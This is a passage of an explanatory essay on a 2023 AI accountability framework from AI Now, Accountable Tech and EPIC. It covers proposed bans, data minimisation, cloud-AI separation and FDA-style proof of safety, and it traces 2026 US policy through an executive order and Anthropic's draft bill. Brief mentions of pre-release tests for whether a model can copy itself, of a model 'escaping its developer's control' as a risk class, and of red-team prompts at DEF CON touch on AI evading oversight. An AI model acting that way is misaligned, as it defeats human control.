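| Fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers | Nothing outright; the Act treats hiring and management software as high-risk |

The three exceptions let police use live facial recognition to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The ban does not cover searching recorded footage afterwards or shops that scan their customers as Rite Aid did, although European data-protection law restricts scanning by shops. The same law gives people, including job applicants, a right not to face significant decisions made solely by a machine, with exceptions that include explicit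 consent.

Those exceptions matter because a flat ban also prohibits some valuable uses. The groups' ban on inferring psychological states would cover software that helps a doctor detect depression from a patient's voice. Their ban on remote identification would stop the police from using it to look for a kidnapped child in a railway station. The groups allowed no exceptions and did not discuss the benefits that would be lost.

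A list of banned uses can also become outdated. When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, Article 5 did not mention "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Lawmakers had to amend the Act to ban them, and the new ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The groups had already asked in 2023 for a ban on spreading such images without consent.

The groups' usual reply to such objections was that complicated rules favour the largest companies. A big firm can pay for studies showing that its emotion-recognition software is proportionate, but a start-up can't, nor can a worker whom the software has marked as disengaged. This reply is convincing for social scoring, because it is hard to think of a good use that a ban would block, but less so for facial recognition, which can save lives. For facial recognition, a ban with a short list of exceptions, as in the EU, looks like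 the better design, even though lawyers will argue over what each exception covers.

### Personal data

The groups also proposed strict data minimisation. A firm could collect and use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary to provide a product the person had asked for. A map app could use a user's location to give directions, for example, but could not keep it to train an unrelated model. The groups would also have banned most reuse and sharing of personal data, as well as surveillance advertising, which targets people using what companies have learned by tracking them. They wanted these rules partly to promote competition, because they thought the largest companies owed much of their dominance to the personal data they held.

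The groups wanted to ban all collection and processing of biometric data in hiring. This would have helped job applicants more than the ban on automated hiring, because it would have stopped software from analysing an applicant's face in a video interview even if a recruiter made the final decision.

The groups took their definition of sensitive data from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached a vote of the full House. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in June 2024 when the committee cancelled a session to consider it. Maryland passed its own law that year with a "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data.

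### Separating the cloud from AI

The most drastic proposal was structural separation, which would have barred dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a "beneficial interest" in, large-scale commercial AI. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the business of renting it out. All three also sell AI, so they compete with some of their own customers. The groups also wanted to stop dominant providers from favouring their own products and from using business customers' private data to compete with them.

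The groups mentioned railways and banks as precedents without going into detail, drawing on *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, an article Lina Khan wrote before she became chair of the FTC. Some American railways once owned coal mines and could overcharge rival mines or leave them short of wagons. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced or owned. Similarly, a bank that owned a steelworks could refuse loans to competing steelworks. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 and later amendments keep most companies that own banks out of ordinary commerce.

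The railway law became easy to avoid after the Supreme Court held in 1909 that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it merely owned shares. The groups' phrase "beneficial interest" would close that loophole, which matters because cloud companies often invest in AI developers without buying them outright. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google also owned a stake in Anthropic.

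The Justice Department sought something similar in November 2024, when it asked the court in its monopoly case over Google's search engine to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. It dropped the request in March 2025, saying a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future ones. AI developers need a great deal of money and computing power. Cloud companies have supplied much of both, and the groups did not say who would replace them.

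## Making companies prove their systems are not harmful

The third principle would require companies to prove that their software is not harmful before anyone could use it. A rejected job applicant, for example, would no longer have to prove that hiring software was harmful. AI Now, Accountable Tech and EPIC wanted requirements of this kind for both large AI models and automated decision systems.

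### The comparison with medicines

A drug company screens thousands of compounds for a few promising ones, tests those in the laboratory and on animals, and asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try one on people. Three phases of clinical trials follow. The company then applies to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers decide whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. Accountable Tech and its partners say that roughly one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved.

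The groups called this a "helpful guidepost" and said AI rules would have to move faster. Their own demands match some of the stages and leave others out:

| Stage for a new drug | What the groups asked of an AI company |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Document how it looks for foreseeable harms and how it would reduce them |
| Permission to begin trials on people | No permission, though it must show at every stage that it is obeying the law |
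| Three phases of trials | Tests suited to the type of system, and evidence that it works as advertised |
| FDA review | Approval by an unnamed regulator, which may demand more tests or changes |
| Label | A public version of the documentation in a federal database |
| Monitoring | Yearly civil rights and privacy assessments, independent audits, a complaints channel and quick reports of serious risks |
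| New application for a significant change | Nothing comparable |

The last row shows a serious gap. A pill stays the same after approval, but a company may retrain its model a month later and sell something the regulator never reviewed. Yearly audits would catch some of these changes, but late.

Companies would also have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, what it is for, and how to opt out or reach a human. Makers of generative AI would follow common standards for showing where a picture or recording came from, though the groups admitted these standards were "far from a panacea". The groups also wanted to ban certain deceptive uses, such as tricking people out of voting or impersonating someone to defraud others. These bans would be bright-line rules, so a company could not avoid them by showing that its model was otherwise safe.

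### How the proof would differ

The groups accepted that different systems need different tests. They mentioned a tool that looks for early signs of disease and a general-purpose language model, but did not describe the tests.

They are fairly easy to imagine for the disease tool. Suppose the company tries it on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the disease. The tool flags 45 of the sick patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. It misses five sick people, and about two thirds of those it flags are healthy. A reviewer can compare these figures with those of doctors reading the same scans, check whether the tool does worse for women or older patients, and reach a decision.

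A language model can't be scored on a single job, because people use the same model to write software, ask about a rash and draft a will. The developer can test for known dangers, such as help with a weapon, but a good result shows only that these testers failed with these questions. At DEF CON, the best-known trick never worked, while questions with a false assumption often did, so a test based on the trick alone would have been badly misleading. Other companies also build the model into products that its developer has never seen. The groups allowed for this by matching each company's duties to its role in the supply chain, which helps divide the work but doesn't reduce the number of possible harms.

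### What "not harmful" would mean

Taken literally, the third principle would keep the disease tool off the market because it would wrongly reassure five sick patients. But if doctors working alone would have missed 15 of the 50, using the tool would mean ten fewer missed diagnoses. Drug reviewers accept side effects when the benefits are larger, so "not harmful" is a stricter standard than the one used in drug review, which the groups used as their example.

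The three groups' detailed demands are milder than the slogan that companies must prove their systems are not harmful. The groups asked companies to account for harms before release and to propose ways of reducing them "where that is possible", which implies that some harm will remain. A workable law would have to follow these milder demands.

Drug law developed similarly. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were safe. In 1962, it also required proof that the drugs worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. The groups' demand that an AI system work as advertised is a step towards the 1962 rule. The demand will have little effect on a general-purpose model if the developer advertises nothing specific enough to test.

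### Who would judge the proof

The groups wrote that they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", and Winters told CyberScoop that they were not endorsing a new regulator. But they also wrote about what regulators might require "before approval", which implies that some authority would have to grant it.

The FDA could judge the evidence for the disease tool, since it already regulates medical AI as a device. The EEOC is the obvious candidate for hiring software, but it investigates complaints and has no power to keep a product off the market. No agency had that job for general-purpose language models. The groups had a good reason to avoid the question of who would judge, since they suspected the industry of calling for a new agency to gain time. But a burden of proof has no effect unless someone can rule that a company has failed to meet it.

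This gap also affects the groups' position on audits. They distrusted any system that relies mainly on audits, yet their framework requires yearly third-party audits. These positions are consistent as long as a regulator has already approved the product and the audit is a second check. Without that approval, the audit becomes the main check, which is what the groups objected to.

An outside auditor is freer to report bad results than an employee, who may fear for her job, or a hired contractor, who may fear losing the next contract. The groups proposed giving outside auditors full access to the company's data and to the model's API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, and making the assessments public. But they did not say who would choose and pay the auditors. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has much the same reason to be lenient as a contractor. A regulator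 could remove most of that pressure by assigning auditors and collecting the fee itself, though it would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

### The case against approval

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against this type of regulation in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, an essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. They published it on 5 June 2023, two months before the framework, in response to proposals then before the Senate.

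They first argued that Congress creates a specialised agency when a subject needs special knowledge, but judging a self-driving car takes different knowledge from judging a music generator, and existing agencies already have most of that knowledge. A regulator for all AI would therefore oversee the whole economy. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The leading companies would help write the rules and could write them to raise their rivals' costs.

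Thierer and Chilson's objections to audits apply more directly to the three groups. They argued that auditing an algorithm, unlike checking whether figures add up, requires ranking values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and that no science can settle the ranking. Developers also update their systems weekly or even daily, so an audit might be out of date before it was finished. Thierer and Chilson preferred to examine each use of AI separately, see whether markets and existing agencies already deal with its risks, and fill the gaps that remain.

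The argument about expertise is strong against a single AI agency, but the groups had not asked for one, and existing agencies could apply the third principle within their own fields. The argument about values is only partly right, because legislators can settle some of the trade-offs in advance, as they do in drug law by requiring that benefits outweigh risks. The argument about speed is harder to answer. Requiring new approval only for significant changes would help, but someone would have to define "significant" for software whose behaviour can shift after a small update.

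A 2026 sequel, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, adds that delays in approval also do harm. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Experts estimate that delays to drugs of this type lead to thousands of deaths a year. Officials have reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a bad drug but seldom notices the people who died waiting for a good one. The obvious counterexample is thalidomide, which the FDA refused to approve when other countries had. A fair account of drug approval has to count both the harm it prevents and the harm its delays cause, and the same would be true for AI.

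The sequel also raises a free speech concern, since requiring approval for tools that generate text might amount to censorship in advance. Whether it did would depend on what the law regulated. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The worry about large firms is the most awkward for the groups because they had raised it themselves when arguing against complicated rules. A start-up that sells hiring software would find it much harder than Microsoft to pay for documentation, testing and a yearly audit. The groups proposed no exemption or subsidy for small companies.

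### Licensing only the strongest models

Some AI companies had themselves proposed approval before release, but for a much smaller set of products. In his Senate testimony of May 2023, Sam Altman called for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Under his proposal, a model would have to pass tests before release, such as whether it can copy itself, and independent experts would check the results. Microsoft also lobbied for licensing. In July, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them from technology companies, suggested requiring a government licence for the wide release of a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current abilities), and possibly for developing one. They also proposed subsidies to help small organisations with the cost.

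These plans would spare most start-ups, since few of them train such models. They also give the company a definite list of tests to pass, which is easier than proving in general that a system is harmless. Their weakness is that they leave out the hiring software and other decision systems that most worried the groups. Such software can treat thousands of applicants unfairly even if it is far less advanced than a frontier model.

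### AI Now looks again at the FDA

AI Now returned to the drug comparison after publishing the framework. It brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others who knew the FDA or AI well, and published the results in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Many participants concluded that the United States did not need an FDA for AI, "at least not in that exact form".

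They found that drug-style approval suits finished applications best, because a reviewer can check whether an application works for a stated purpose. For general-purpose models they saw "potentially intractable challenges", the main one being that nobody can list every possible harm in advance. They suggested financial regulation as a better guide for these models. Kak and Myers West had made that comparison in April 2023, before the groups replaced it with a comparison to drugs. At a minimum, they wanted developers to document their models and training data so that companies building on those models could test their own products. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell reached a similar view in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Their reasons why simple drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly included the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about harms.

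AI Now's study also corrects the wording of the third principle. According to the study, AI will always carry some potential for harm, so a regulator needs evidence of the benefits to judge whether they are greater. The FDA and a drug company agree in advance on an "end point", the result that will count as success. They sometimes accept an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, when waiting for the final outcome would take too long. A regulator could agree on similar end points for hiring software, perhaps how well the people it recommends later do their jobs, but would struggle to choose one for a chatbot.

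The FDA's power comes mainly from controlling which drugs can enter the market. A company that can't sell a drug without approval has a strong reason to supply evidence, and the agency has much less leverage once the drug is on sale. AI companies don't need such approval to release their systems. The leverage that approval gives a regulator is the best argument for requiring proof before release. The history of drug regulation also supports the groups' claim that this requirement would produce knowledge, because drug companies did much of the research into how their products work only after the law required it.

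But AI Now also described weaknesses that the groups had not mentioned in 2023. By one estimate, fees from drug companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency has to report to those companies on how it spends the money. An AI regulator would probably have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose products it would be judging. Buyers of AI are also a weaker second safeguard than doctors, because an employer who buys hiring software does not have the kind of duty to applicants that a doctor has to patients.

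### Who could do the checking

In 2025, Narayanan and colleagues compared the groups' framework with four other proposals: OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and an outline by four US senators. They asked what would have to be true for each proposal to work.

All five proposals depend on companies disclosing information about how they develop AI. Four assume that the government has enough skilled staff for technical work such as setting standards, and four assume that capable outside auditors exist. Narayanan and her colleagues doubted that the country had enough of either, citing a shortage of technical talent and research that found auditors lacked independence and worked to poorly defined standards. They did not test whether any proposal would succeed. The framework would need more auditors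 than a plan limited to a few frontier developers, because it calls for yearly audits of so many systems.

Lack of money is part of the problem. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC, which does much of the existing enforcement against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. The EEOC has since cut many of the specialists who could have judged hiring software. If a law required companies to submit proof now, agencies would receive many documents but have few people able to assess them critically. Congress could start with a few high-risk uses and add others as agencies hire staff.

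### Who bears the burden in 2026

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the Republican president's chief economic adviser, used language similar to the groups'. He said the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then played this down.

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained, it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to set a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of models above the threshold can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also states that it creates no licensing requirement.

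Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wide release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

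In practice, then, a company has to satisfy officials before releasing one of the strongest models. The groups had asked for that, but they also wanted published documentation and clear rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not released its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. According to the Center for American Progress, officials had reportedly finished it in early August but declined to make it public. Outsiders also cannot tell what evidence would be enough, or whether two companies would get the same treatment. The GPT-5.6 case weakens the argument about delay, since the wait lasted 12 days, while a drug can take years. But a 12-day check cannot show that a model is harmless in general.

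Critics disagreed about the remedy. One contributor to Just Security thought the order's main flaw was that it left review voluntary and so could not bind a developer who refused. Another argued that the president could not lawfully have made review compulsory unless Congress had authorized it by statute.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators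 could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The groups' own audits have the same weakness, though the groups at least wanted approval first. Anthropic called the draft's wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

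Going to court has an advantage after the events of June, because a judge would decide instead of officials who may dislike the company. But the developer holds most of the evidence about its model, so the government would often have to prove a danger without access to that evidence. Congress could require companies to supply the evidence first and still give them a right to appeal to a court.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI backed it in September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

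The order, Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act all deal with the most advanced models. None of them would make a company that sells hiring software prove anything to the applicants its software sorts, so a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination still has to find the evidence herself.
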